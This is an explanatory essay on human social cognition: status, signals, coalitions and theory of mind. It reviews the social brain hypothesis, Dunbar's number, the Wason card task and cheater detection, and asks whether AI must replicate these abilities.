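# Predicting status, signals and alliances: what human social cognition does, and whether AI must match it

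## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Social cognition is the mental processes people and other animals use to perceive, remember, predict and respond to one another. People guess quickly, and mostly without effort, who outranks whom, what someone hopes to achieve by a display, and who will side with whom in a dispute. Some argue that evolution specialised the human mind for making these guesses, that they will therefore be hard for machines, and that an AI able to do most human mental work would still need to be able to make them. Primatologists and psychologists have studied social cognition in humans and animals since the 1960s, and AI researchers have joined them more recently.

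Suppose a newcomer without an organisation chart joins a meeting of five colleagues who have worked together for years. Within a few minutes, the newcomer has to guess whom the others will defer to, whether a colleague who volunteers that they have a doctorate from a famous university is telling the truth, and which of the five will vote together on the choice of supplier.

### The terms

The guess about deference concerns *status*, a person's rank in a group, measured by the deference and influence that others grant. Somebody at the table can have status for two reasons. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, following a scheme by Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, defines *dominance* as influence gained through threat or fear, whether of violence or of having resources withheld. *Prestige* is influence that others grant freely to a skilled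 or knowledgeable person because they want to stay close and learn. A room going quiet when the budget-holder frowns looks like dominance, while everyone glancing at the engineer before answering a technical question looks like prestige. Dominance is common among social animals, but Henrich and Gil-White think prestige is unique to humans, who depend unusually heavily on learning from one another.

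The mention of the doctorate is a *signal*, a display or act that changes what others believe about the sender and exists because it does. Biologists use a stricter definition that leaves out belief. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* uses Thom Scott-Phillips's version, in which a signal affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the response also evolved. A shove also makes another animal move, but it isn't a signal because it works without an evolved response. *The Indexical Voice* distinguishes signals, which are information that an individual gives, from cues, which are information that an individual gives off. As a cue, a loud voice may imply strength whether or not the speaker is advertising it. Cues can evolve into signals when exaggerating them brings an advantage, so the newcomer cannot assume that a confident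 voice is only a cue.

A *coalition* is a set of individuals who support one another against others in a conflict. *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution* describes the most common form among animals as an individual stepping into an ongoing conflict to support one side. Two friends at work become a coalition only when one supports the other against someone else, as when a third colleague attacks one friend's budget and the other objects. An *in-group* is the group a person considers themselves part of. Its members need not take the same side in a conflict, so engineers may think of themselves as "us" and still disagree about which supplier to use.

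People do all of this under *social norms*, which are shared and usually unwritten standards of appropriate behaviour in a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts both the rule against breaking promises and the rule about how close to stand to someone while talking as norms. Norms affect how much people can learn from a signal. A newcomer to an office learns little about a speaker's character from hearing about their doctorate if everyone there recites their credentials on meeting a stranger, and rather more if nobody else does.

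*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, including beliefs that are false. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the classic test, a story about two sisters. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. A child who understands that Sally will look on the table can attribute a false belief to her. Similarly, one of the five people in the meeting missed the email about the preferred supplier's price rise and will vote believing the old price still applies. But theory of mind is only part of social cognition. The newcomer can learn quite a lot about who defers to whom by watching who interrupts whom, without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

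### Where the idea came from

The *social brain hypothesis*, also called the *Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis*, claims that life in complex groups was a main cause of large brains in primates, including humans. Before the 1980s, most researchers thought that intelligence had evolved to solve physical problems such as finding food and avoiding danger, and that complex societies were a by-product (Byrne 2018, *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*). Alison Jolly proposed the reverse in 1966. The lemurs she studied were highly social but seemed inept with objects, so she suggested that social life might have come first and general intelligence grown out of it. Nicholas Humphrey reached a similar view in Cambridge, where he was worrying about how nearly bare cages affected monkeys' minds when he noticed that the monkeys had each other to deal with. In a postscript to his essay *The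 social function of intellect* (1976), he credits Jolly with anticipating several of its points. In *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), Frans de Waal used quotations from Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees chose their allies. Byrne and Andrew Whiten took up the allusion in the title of *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), which reprinted the early theoretical papers alongside newer studies. The word "Machiavellian" is slightly misleading, because they meant it to cover friendship, reconciliation and help for relatives as much as deceit.

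### The argument about machines

Humphrey's essay is about animals, and the only computer in it controls a "social robot" that Humphrey proposed as a partner for testing the social skill of living subjects. Moving from the essay to a claim about AI requires two more terms. A *language model* is an AI system that developers train on an enormous amount of human writing to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The best-known chatbots are language models. *General AI* means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people can do, though definitions differ on whether that includes social skill.

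The argument then has four premises:

1. Natural selection made people good at predicting status, signals and alliances.
2. The competence is specialised and largely unconscious.
3. What evolution took long to build is hard to engineer.
4. A general AI must deal with people.

Humphrey supplies the classic case for the premise about selection. Apes show impressive reasoning in the laboratory, yet their practical life in the wild seems to need very little of it. Chimpanzees learn to fish for termites by trial and error or by copying, and the gorillas Humphrey watched for two months had little to do except eat, sleep and play. Humphrey argued that the intellect is for dealing with other members of the group. A social animal has to forecast the effects of its own behaviour and the likely behaviour of others, using ambiguous evidence that changes partly because of its own actions. As in chess,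 each move opens several possible replies, so planning ahead means following a branching tree of them. Because the rivals belong to the same breeding population, any heritable gain in outwitting them spreads and raises the standard for everyone, a process Humphrey called a ratchet.

The hypothesis is appealing but has been slow to test, and the main evidence comes from comparisons across species. Experiments with lemurs, which Duke Today (2013) describes as the first to test the link between group size and social intelligence in several species, supported it. However, some species had gained social skill without gaining larger brains, which is awkward for the many studies that use brain size as their measure. Byrne no longer thinks the hypothesis can completely explain why animals differ in intelligence. Even if selection favoured a skill, people aren't necessarily good at it. A ratchet improves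 bluffers as well as those who try to see through them, so the newcomer may be very well equipped to judge others and still be wrong about the doctorate. Only studies that compare people's guesses with the truth can show how accurate they are.

The premise that people have a specialised, unconscious social competence combines two claims, and the claim that it is unconscious has better support. *Social cognition* (Frith, 2008) describes experiments in which people react physically to fearful faces they are not aware of having seen. In another experiment, some of the faces on a screen consistently looked away from where a target would appear. Participants did not notice the pattern, but they later rated those faces as less trustworthy. Automatic judgements may not be accurate, however. Frith reports that people largely agree on which unknown faces look untrustworthy, and that the brain responds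 to such faces even when the viewer is attending to something else, but that there is no evidence that these judgements are valid. Frith presumes that people pick them up from their culture.

The claim that social cognition is specialised is much less secure, partly because the founders of the idea, Jolly and Humphrey, both proposed that social life had produced *general* intelligence. Humphrey did think that the general intellect kept a social slant, so that a gambler keeps betting on red as if the roulette wheel might eventually give in to persistence. But such a slant is far from a separate mechanism for reading rank. Byrne lists the choice between a social "module" and an all-round intellectual advance among the ambiguities that have made the hypothesis so hard to test. If people predict alliances with the same mechanisms they use for everything else, an AI with enough general ability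 might need little or nothing extra to make social predictions. The relevant evidence is whether social skill varies independently of other skills in development, after brain injury or between individuals.

The inference that a skill that evolved slowly will be hard to engineer resembles Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. The inference is weaker here for two reasons. First, some of the competence may be simpler than it looks. Zuberbühler and Byrne (2006), in *Social cognition*, suggest that monkeys' tactics of deception and cooperation may need little more than an efficient memory for individuals and their relationships of kinship, dominance and favours. Computers keep such records well once somebody supplies the observations. Second, a language model does not have to repeat the evolutionary history, because it learns from text by people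 who already had the skill and wrote at great length about how people treat one another.

Early tests of AI systems gave conflicting results on whether that is enough. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-old children, and others in which small changes to the same kind of story caused the models to make mistakes. Those models are now several generations old, so neither result is much evidence of what current systems can do.

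Whether a general AI must deal with people depends less on experiments than on what one counts as general AI and which jobs one has in mind. Chairing a supplier meeting requires a view on who defers to whom, while proving a theorem does not. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, go further. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, they argue that natural intelligence emerges in networks of interacting agents, and that AI progress is coming to depend less on absorbing existing data than on generating new data. This is a claim about how to reach human-like AI. A system developed this way might then be used to study protein structures, and one developed another way might be very good in meetings.

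### Three conclusions, and three meanings of "replicate"

People who find the argument persuasive tend to conclude that social prediction is hard for machines, that it is necessary for general AI, and that AI must do it in the human way. Any one of these conclusions can be true without the others. Reading a calendar, for example, is necessary for almost any office assistant but easy. The first conclusion follows, if at all, from the premises about specialisation and engineering, while the second rests on the premise about dealing with people. None of the four premises implies the third, which needs a further premise that no other method works. That premise is not obviously true, since a program could count how often each pair of colleagues voted together in ten years of minutes and forecast the supplier vote tolerably well without representing any friendships or grudges.

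Whether such a program would have "replicated" the newcomer's ability depends on whether the word means matching the newcomer's predictions, sharing the mechanism behind them, or sharing the newcomer's motives.

Hu and colleagues distinguish predictions from the mechanism that produces them. A person sees an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* using some mapping *f*. A model given the same action infers *M′* using its own mapping *f′*. Behaviour-matching requires that *M* = *M′*, and computation-matching requires that *f* = *f′*. Computation-matching is the stricter standard, because the same mapping guarantees the same answer, but a different mapping can also produce it. They give the example of a lookup table that returns the right product for every pair of numbers in a test without multiplying. They attribute much of the disagreement over whether language models "have" theory of mind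 to ambiguity about which standard applies, since the favourable studies mostly compare answers and the unfavourable ones mostly examine how the model reaches them.

A lookup table fails on any pair of numbers it does not contain, which is a good reason to care about mechanism but not yet a reason to insist on the human one. A laptop's processor multiplies in binary, which is not how children learn to do it at school, and it still handles new numbers. Requiring AI to share the human mechanism is harder still in the social case, because psychologists disagree about what the human *f* is. People may hold something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and use it to work out the mental states behind an action. They may imagine what they would do in the other person's position. Or they may read mental states fairly directly from visible features.

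Predicting status is also different from wanting it. The forum post *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that human brains reliably learn what "high status" is, although its markers vary enormously between cultures, and that evolution also connected this concept to motivation and planning. An AI could have the concept without the connection, as an anthropologist can chart the ranks of a village without wanting to climb them. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that human love and friendship depended on features of natural selection that are missing from gradient descent, the repeated small numerical adjustments by which developers train AI systems. If the same is true of the desire for status, AI systems would normally learn to predict status without wanting it. The separation may be less clean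 for language models, because they learn by imitating text, much of it by people who did want status, and a model that has learned to continue a boast convincingly can also produce one of its own.

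## Did evolution specialise the human mind for social prediction?

Selection for social skill could have improved general intelligence, as Jolly and Humphrey thought, or it could have produced *specialised mechanisms*, which are mental processes that selection shaped for one kind of problem. Researchers have mostly looked for evidence of this selection by comparing brain sizes across species, and for evidence of specialisation by studying how people reason and which abilities they lose after brain damage.

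### Group size and the number 150

In the early 1990s, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar asked whether social life or the search for food better explained primates' large brains. His main measure was the *neocortex ratio*, which is the volume of the neocortex, an outer part of the brain involved in memory and learning, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, he found that group size rose with this ratio, while the ecological variables showed no such link. He suggested that the number of neurons limits how much information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can monitor at once.

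Many of those relationships are alliances. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, describes small networks of grooming partners who protect one another from harassment by the rest of the group. Larger groups bring more harassment, so their members spend more time grooming their allies. The hypothesis is about the difficulty of keeping track of who supports whom, and group size is thus a rough proxy for that difficulty.

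Dunbar fitted a line to 36 genera of primates:

log *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log *C*

Here *N* is the average group size and *C* is the neocortex ratio, which accounted for 76% of the variation in group size. A human brain of about 1,252 cubic centimetres has about 1,007 of neocortex and 245 of everything else, so *C* is 1,007 divided by 245, or 4.1. The equation then gives log *N* = 2.17, which makes *N* about 148. This figure, rounded to 150, became known as "Dunbar's number".

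The extrapolation is long, because the human ratio is about 50% higher than any other primate's. Dunbar acknowledged that statisticians disapprove of extrapolating so far, and gave a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 231. He then looked for groups of the predicted size among hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. Their groups came in three sizes: camps of 30 to 50 people, clans or villages of 100 to 200, and tribes of 500 to 2,500. The middle groups averaged 148 people in the nine societies with accurate counts. The match is striking, but slightly less so because Dunbar had three levels to choose from and asked only whether any groups of the right size existed. He did have a reason to prefer the middle level, since its members know one another personally.

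*'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind, 2021) repeated the extrapolation with newer data and methods that allow for shared ancestry. Two related monkey species may both live in large groups because their common ancestor did, so counting them as independent cases exaggerates the evidence. The paper's main estimates for humans ranged from 16 to 109, depending on the method and the measure of brain size. Its preferred model gave an average group of 69 people, with a 95% interval from 4 to 292. The paper also points out that the extrapolation predicts an average, whereas people usually quote 150 as a ceiling, as when the Swedish Tax Authority reorganised its offices to stay below that number.

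In *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His ‘Number’ Still Counts*, Dunbar (2021) replied that the critics had used the wrong kind of regression. Ordinary least-squares regression assumes that the variable on the horizontal axis, here brain size, contains no error. If it does, the slope comes out too shallow. Dunbar had used reduced major axis regression, which allows for error in both variables. The least-squares slope equals the reduced major axis slope multiplied by the correlation, so least squares would have reduced Dunbar's slope from 3.389 to about 2.96. The gap between the two methods' predictions grows as the lines extend beyond the data. For one dataset, according to Dunbar, least squares predicts a human group of 71 and his method predicts 158. He adds that primates fall into four "grades", with roughly parallel lines at different heights, and that a single line through all of them is again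 too shallow.

This is a reasonable defence of the estimate, although Dunbar wrote in 1993 that least squares gave an equation of about the same magnitude. It is a weaker defence against imprecision, since a steeper line doesn't by itself narrow an interval that runs from 4 to 292. Dunbar also appeals to direct counts of human groups, from telephone networks to Christmas card lists, but Lindenfors and colleagues cite other counts that give quite different numbers. Little of the argument about selection depends on the number, because social life could have driven the growth of primate brains even if people have no fixed limit of 150 relationships.

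### Food or company?

A more serious challenge is that group size may not explain brain size at all. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) used a much larger sample of species than earlier studies and controlled for body size and ancestry. It found that fruit-eating primates had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while group size, mating system and social system explained nothing further. According to DeCasien's *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the project began with two studies that were both presented as support for the social brain hypothesis, although one had found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other in species where several males and females live and mate together.

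Fruit could matter because it grows in patches that ripen at different times and often has a protective skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought than eating leaves. It could also matter because it provides more energy, and brains use a lot of energy. If fruit matters only for its energy, diet makes large brains possible but doesn't explain what they are for. Dunbar and Shultz (2017) take this view in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* They argue that predators made larger groups worthwhile, that larger groups demanded more social skill, and that better food then provided the energy for the larger brains this skill required. They support this sequence with path analysis, a statistical method for comparing possible chains of cause and effect.

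Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, develops the same account using 31 pairs of related primates. Primates can defend themselves against predators by growing larger bodies or living in larger groups. Dunbar finds that brain size increased where they relied on groups, and that it could increase significantly only where they also ate more fruit. Two studies found no link between brain size and group size, but he dismisses them because he argues they tested what constrains brain growth rather than what causes it. Dunbar also has to infer causes from correlations, and he uses how much a species lives on the ground as a proxy for the danger from predators.

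*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains why a correlation between brain size and group size can't settle whether social life made brains grow. The same correlation would appear if brains grew for some other reason and larger brains then allowed animals to live in larger groups.

The results also depend on what researchers measure. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses. Sociality was consistently associated with absolute brain volume and with measures of the neocortex, whereas diet was associated with brain size relative to body size. Dunbar's original result and DeCasien's may therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) reports a similar difference within the front of the brain.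 Population density, the study's proxy for social difficulty, had about as large an effect as daily travel distance on the size of the frontal pole, but no significant effect on the size of a neighbouring region involved in planning and control.

Results also depend on the choice of data and statistical controls. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) found that the published link between fruit and brain size was no longer statistically significant in a larger dataset, while a previously non-significant result became significant. Overall, the conclusion that gives *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) its title seems about right.

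Studies of other animals don't consistently support the simple version of the hypothesis. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* (2018) compares solitary African mole-rats with species that live in highly cooperative colonies, and finds no evidence that the social species have larger brains. It suggests that group living favours large brains only when individuals compete by Machiavellian means. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the hypothesis within a single species, but *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) contradicts it for octopuses and their relatives.

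Brain size is an indirect measure of skill. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) reports more direct evidence, from tests of the animals themselves. Macaque species with strict hierarchies differed in temperament from species with relaxed ones, but not much in how well they tracked what others know. The strictness of a hierarchy, at least, does not seem to have a large effect on mindreading.

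### A model of the human brain

Comparisons across primates may also miss whatever was unique to humans, whose brains tripled in size over about four million years. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to infer the causes of this growth by simulating the life of a female who divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses a lot of energy, but it lets her learn skills that bring in more.

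She uses those skills on four kinds of problem: facing nature alone, facing nature with a partner, competing against another individual, and joining a partner to compete against another pair. The researchers varied the mix until the adult brain and body came out at human size. The best match had 60% ecological problems faced alone, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between pairs and no competition between individuals. The 60% is the share of problems in the simulated life that she faces alone against nature, not the share of human brain growth that ecology caused. The model supports an ecological explanation for a different reason, which is that adding social problems did not make brains expand in the right way.

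Humphrey's ratchet depends on rivalry, but rivalry does poorly in the model. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains that when one competitor becomes more skilled, so do the others, so each gains little extra energy from its larger brain and ends up with a body that is too small. Ecological problems do not escalate in this way, since a nut does not become harder when someone learns to crack it. Cooperation tends to shrink brains, because individuals can rely on their partners' skills. In the version of the model that produces Neanderthals, whose brains were slightly larger than those of modern humans, 80% of the problems are ecological and 20% cooperative.

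In later work with the model, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) finds that the human brain could have expanded without direct selection for brain size. In the simulation, selection acts on the number of mature egg follicles, which determines fertility, and brain size increases because development links it to follicle number. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe the large brain in the model as a by-product.

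The model assumes that all skills serve to obtain energy, and that the chance of survival is the same at every age whatever the individual does. It therefore gives no value to an ally who prevents a killing, or to a large group that keeps away predators such as leopards, which is the benefit at the centre of Dunbar's account. The model is good evidence that rivalry over food alone would not have produced a human body and brain, but much weaker evidence about rivalry in general. McElreath adds that it leaves out cultural change, which may be the most important omission for humans.

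### What toddlers can do that apes cannot

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks included finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing tools. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts that children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better than both groups of apes on the social ones. The children got about three quarters of the social tasks right, while the apes got roughly a third.

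The children were not ahead on both kinds of task, as they should have been if humans simply had more general intelligence than apes. Herrmann and colleagues instead proposed *cultural intelligence*, the idea that humans have an early advantage in learning from other people and use it to acquire everything else. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that humans tested both groups, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The tests also left out most of what the newcomer in the supplier meeting has to do. No child had to predict who would defer to whom, or who would take which side in a fight.

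On the cultural intelligence account, reading other minds is useful because it helps people learn skills from others, such as how to make a fishhook, whereas the rivalry account holds that it helps people outwit others. The cultural account would explain why ecological problems and social abilities both appear in the evidence, since people solve many ecological problems by learning solutions from others. It also suggests that people should be especially good at noticing whom to learn from, which is close to recognising prestige.

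*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* (2021) tested the two accounts against each other in a game with young children. The children watched an interaction and could then either copy what they had seen or use it to win more stickers from a partner. They mostly kept copying, even when this won them fewer stickers. That favours the cultural account, though a five-year-old's failure to exploit a partner may be weak evidence of what adults evolved to do.

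The term "cultural intelligence" covers several related ideas. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, model how brain size, group size and learning from others could have increased together in humans and other species. Dunbar and Shultz doubt that this works as a general explanation, because cultural learning of complex skills is common in only a few primates, and human ancestors made much the same stone tools for very long periods while their brains grew. They also think it does not explain why animals accept the disadvantages of living in groups, when looser gatherings would be enough to pass on information.

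### The card task

The toddlers' uneven advantage suggests specialisation, but it could also come from learning, since a child of two and a half has already had thousands of hours of attention from adults. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, looked for specialisation in problems that general reasoning should be enough to solve.

They used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

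The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule allows even numbers behind consonants. Usually only about one person in ten gets this right. Most choose the E alone, or the E and the 4.

Now suppose the rule is "if someone is drinking beer, they must be over 18", and the cards describe four people in a bar: one drinking beer, one drinking cola, one aged 25 and one aged 16. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The logical structure is the same, with beer in place of the vowel and being over 18 in place of the even number.

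Familiarity could explain this, since everyone knows about drinking ages. Cosmides therefore invented rules for imaginary cultures, such as one in which a man must have a facial tattoo before he may eat cassava root. About three quarters of participants still chose correctly. She then reversed the rule to "if a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". The correct choice was now to check the tattooed man and the man who was not eating cassava. Most participants instead checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, because they were looking for someone who took the benefit without meeting the requirement.

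Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug found that participants checked the same rule in opposite ways, depending on who could be cheated. The rule was that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Participants who took the employee's part looked for people who had worked the weekend and received no day off, while those who took the employer's part looked for people who had taken the day off without working the weekend.

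Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheaters. Their evolutionary argument is that exchanging favours can persist only if individuals notice who takes without giving. (Better detection also rewards better concealment, and the economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people's brains grew partly for that kind of hypocrisy.)

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a different explanation in 1995. On their account, people draw consequences from a sentence, starting with the ones that come to mind most easily, and stop when they have found enough to make sense of it, rather than analysing it as a logician would. They then check the consequences they have thought of. The easiest consequence of the rule about vowels is that there should be an even number behind the E. The easiest consequence of the rule about beer is that no 16-year-old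 should be drinking any, because the rule exists to forbid that.

If this is right, people should find a rule with no social content easy to check once the forbidden combination comes readily to mind. Sperber and colleagues wrote a story about a machine that prints cards. It should print an E on the back of every card with a 6 on the front, but it has been printing an A on some of them. The manager repairs it and announces that if a card has a 6 on the front, it now has an E on the back. More than half the participants correctly chose to check the 6 and the A, even though the story involved no benefit that anyone could gain by cheating.

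This undermines the claim that *only* cheater detection makes the task easy. Sperber and Girotto later raised a more basic objection, that asking people to find rule-breakers changes the task. Participants then only have to recognise examples of a described kind of person, rather than work out what would make a conditional statement false. The reversed rule and the change of perspective do show that people think about who is getting what from whom, but not that they use a separate mechanism to do it.

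The relevance account is compatible with a specialised mind, however. Sperber co-founded relevance theory, which *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025) classes as domain-specific. According to the theory, people understand what a speaker means through an adaptation for representing others' beliefs and intentions. The dispute over the cards may therefore be about which social ability evolution specialised, with cheater detection and interpreting communication as two candidates.

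### Damaged brains and busy ones

If cheater detection has its own mechanism, an injury might destroy it and leave similar reasoning intact. In 2002, Valerie Stone and colleagues, including Cosmides and Tooby, described a man, R.M., with this pattern. He had extensive damage on both sides of the brain to the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes), the temporal poles and the amygdala.

The test used two kinds of rule. Social contracts had the form "if you take the benefit, you must meet the requirement", and precautions had the form "if you do something dangerous, you must take this safety measure". Healthy participants found the two equally difficult. The patient R.M. got 70% of the precautions right, much like everyone else, but only 39% of the social contracts. Two other patients with damage to some of the same brain areas showed no such gap.

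This is better evidence for specialisation than the original card experiments, because both kinds of rule specify what someone must do and both make the violation easy to picture. A simple version of the relevance account doesn't explain why R.M. failed at one and not the other. But the evidence comes from one man with extensive brain damage. A patient with the reverse pattern, who could spot cheaters but not people taking foolish risks, would strengthen it. Without such a patient, it remains possible that reasoning about social contracts relies more heavily on some general ability, and that healthy people have enough of that ability to handle both kinds of rule.

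*A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* (2024) describes people with damage confined to the orbitofrontal cortex. They behave inappropriately but can still describe social norms correctly. They also do badly on non-social tasks when the rewarded choice suddenly changes, even though they understand the rules. Their social difficulty could therefore come from a general difficulty in adjusting behaviour after bad results.

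Brain scans of healthy people show a similar pattern. In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher compared brain responses to stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. A photograph taken before someone moved a chair shows the chair in the wrong place, much as Sally believes her sandwich is in the wrong place, so the two kinds of story need similar logic. The temporoparietal junction, an area behind and above the ear, responded more strongly to the stories about beliefs. Many studies have since found that this area and parts of the middle of the frontal lobes are active when people think about others' thoughts. Other studies have found brain responses to a person's rank.

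These results show that the adult brain responds differently to thinking about beliefs than to thinking about photographs, but not that evolution produced an area for that purpose. Part of the right temporoparietal junction also responds when something unexpected redirects a person's attention, so its function may be broader than mindreading. More importantly, experience can also produce specialised areas. In people who can read, a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere responds strongly to written words, and it lies in much the same place whichever script they learned. Natural selection could not have produced an area for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and until recently most people couldn't read.

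The same caution applies to findings about social networks. Dunbar and Shultz cite scans in which people with larger networks have more volume in certain frontal and temporal areas, as support for the social brain hypothesis within a single species. But Jérôme Sallet and colleagues found in 2011 that macaques living in larger groups had more grey matter in similar areas, even though the laboratory had set the group sizes. Social life seems to enlarge those areas during an individual's lifetime, which would reflect learning more than selection.

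### Mindreading as a kind of reading

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn to read minds largely from other people, as they learn to read print. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she describes such abilities as products of cultural evolution, passed on through social interaction rather than genes. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* (2024) lists language, theory of mind and empathy among the proposed gadgets. On this view, people genetically inherit much less specific traits: a tendency to attend to faces and voices, a liking for company and powerful general learning abilities.

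Children seem to learn about minds through talk. Claire Hughes and colleagues studied 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins and found that differences in theory of mind owed much more to the children's environments than to their genes. The most telling evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language after a school brought them together in the late 1970s. The first generation of signers had few signs for thinking or believing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that, as adults, they did worse on false-belief tests than younger signers who had more of these signs. The older group's scores improved when they later learned the signs, which suggests that decades of ordinary social life had not been enough without them.

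The main opposing evidence comes from infants and apes, who have had little chance to be taught. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants looked longer when someone with a false belief about where a toy was searched in its real location, as though the infants had expected the person to look in the wrong place. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing results of this kind, and Heyes thinks simpler reactions to novelty could explain many of them. Great apes have passed a similar test by looking towards the place where an actor wrongly believed an object to be. If those results hold up, some basic ability to anticipate how others will act on false beliefs existed long before anyone could talk about it.

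The two positions are partly compatible. An infant could begin with an evolved ability to follow what others see and want, then learn from conversation to explain someone's behaviour by an outdated belief. Dunbar and Shultz, who support the social brain hypothesis, also emphasise learning. They say that people need perhaps two decades to acquire social skills, and that people probably use the same general processes, such as causal reasoning and impulse control, for both social and physical problems.

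Social life was probably one of several pressures that enlarged primate brains, and humans probably have some inborn bias towards learning from and about other people. The case for a dedicated mechanism is fairly weak even for detecting cheating, the most studied ability. None of these experiments directly tests whether humans have one for predicting rank or alliances.

### What each view predicts for a learner with only text

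The theories have different implications for a learner that has read an enormous amount but never met anyone. If Cosmides and Tooby are right, experience gives people too little evidence to work out what counts as cheating, and they manage only because natural selection supplied the concept. A learner without that concept should struggle with unfamiliar exchanges that people find easy, such as the tattoo and the cassava root. But it could learn people's judgements about cheating from their many stories about cheats, so the theory firmly predicts difficulty only in cases unlike anything people have written down.

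Relevance theory implies a broader problem. A sentence rarely contains everything its writer meant. If readers infer the rest using an evolved ability to represent intentions, a learner without that ability should do well on literal meaning but badly on hints, irony and tactful refusals. Here too, though, a great deal of text explains what somebody was hinting at, so such a learner might pick up some of this skill from text.

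Heyes's account is the most encouraging for a system that learns from text. In this account, children acquire theory of mind from talk about thoughts and wishes, and novels and advice columns contain more of that talk than any child will hear. Researchers could test the account by training one system on ordinary text and another on the same amount of text with the mental vocabulary removed. If it is right, the second system should resemble the first generation of Nicaraguan signers. But the children Heyes describes also watch faces and have adults who correct them. What they learn from a glance or a pause should be harder to learn from text, unless the writer describes it.

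Dunbar and Shultz emphasise practice, which suggests a system that learns from text might know the rules of social life better than it can apply them. This gap can occur in people, since patients with orbitofrontal damage can recite a norm and then break it. We would have to test language models to find out how far they fit any of these predictions.

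## How do people work out who ranks above whom?

People judge rank partly from how someone looks and behaves, and partly from how their past conflicts with others turned out. Kumaran, Banino and colleagues (2016) point out in *Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning* that appearance gives a quick, rough guess about a stranger, while knowledge of past encounters is more reliable but often incomplete. The newcomer to the supplier meeting starts with posture, job titles and tone of voice, and an hour later also knows who gave way to whom. They use all this to predict who will win the next disagreement, or whose proposal the others will adopt.

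### Fear and admiration

Dominance and prestige produce different cues, because people defer to dominant individuals out of fear and to prestigious ones to learn from them. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that natural selection favoured people who could identify the best potential teachers and copy them, and that learners then evolved a disposition to flatter and help those teachers in return for being allowed to watch them at close range.

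If this is right, an observer can tell the two kinds of rank apart by what lower-ranking people do. *Social Status* points out that lower-ranking people avoid dominant individuals but seek out prestigious ones. Dominant individuals also take their privileges and treat deference as their right. In the meeting, an empty chair on each side of the budget-holder would suggest dominance, and colleagues pulling up chairs beside the engineer would suggest prestige. An observer who can tell which is which can expect the budget-holder's influence to shrink once someone else controls the budget, and the engineer's to last until the group finds a better engineer.

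A newcomer who knows nothing about engineering can still see whom the others consult. Henrich and Gil-White think learners use this shortcut instead of assessing everyone's skill themselves. *Rethinking prestige bias* (Chellappoo, 2020) describes the resulting tendency to copy people whom others respect, which some researchers think shapes much of what cultures pass on. The shortcut can go wrong if everyone is watching everyone else, because attention then attracts more attention regardless of skill.

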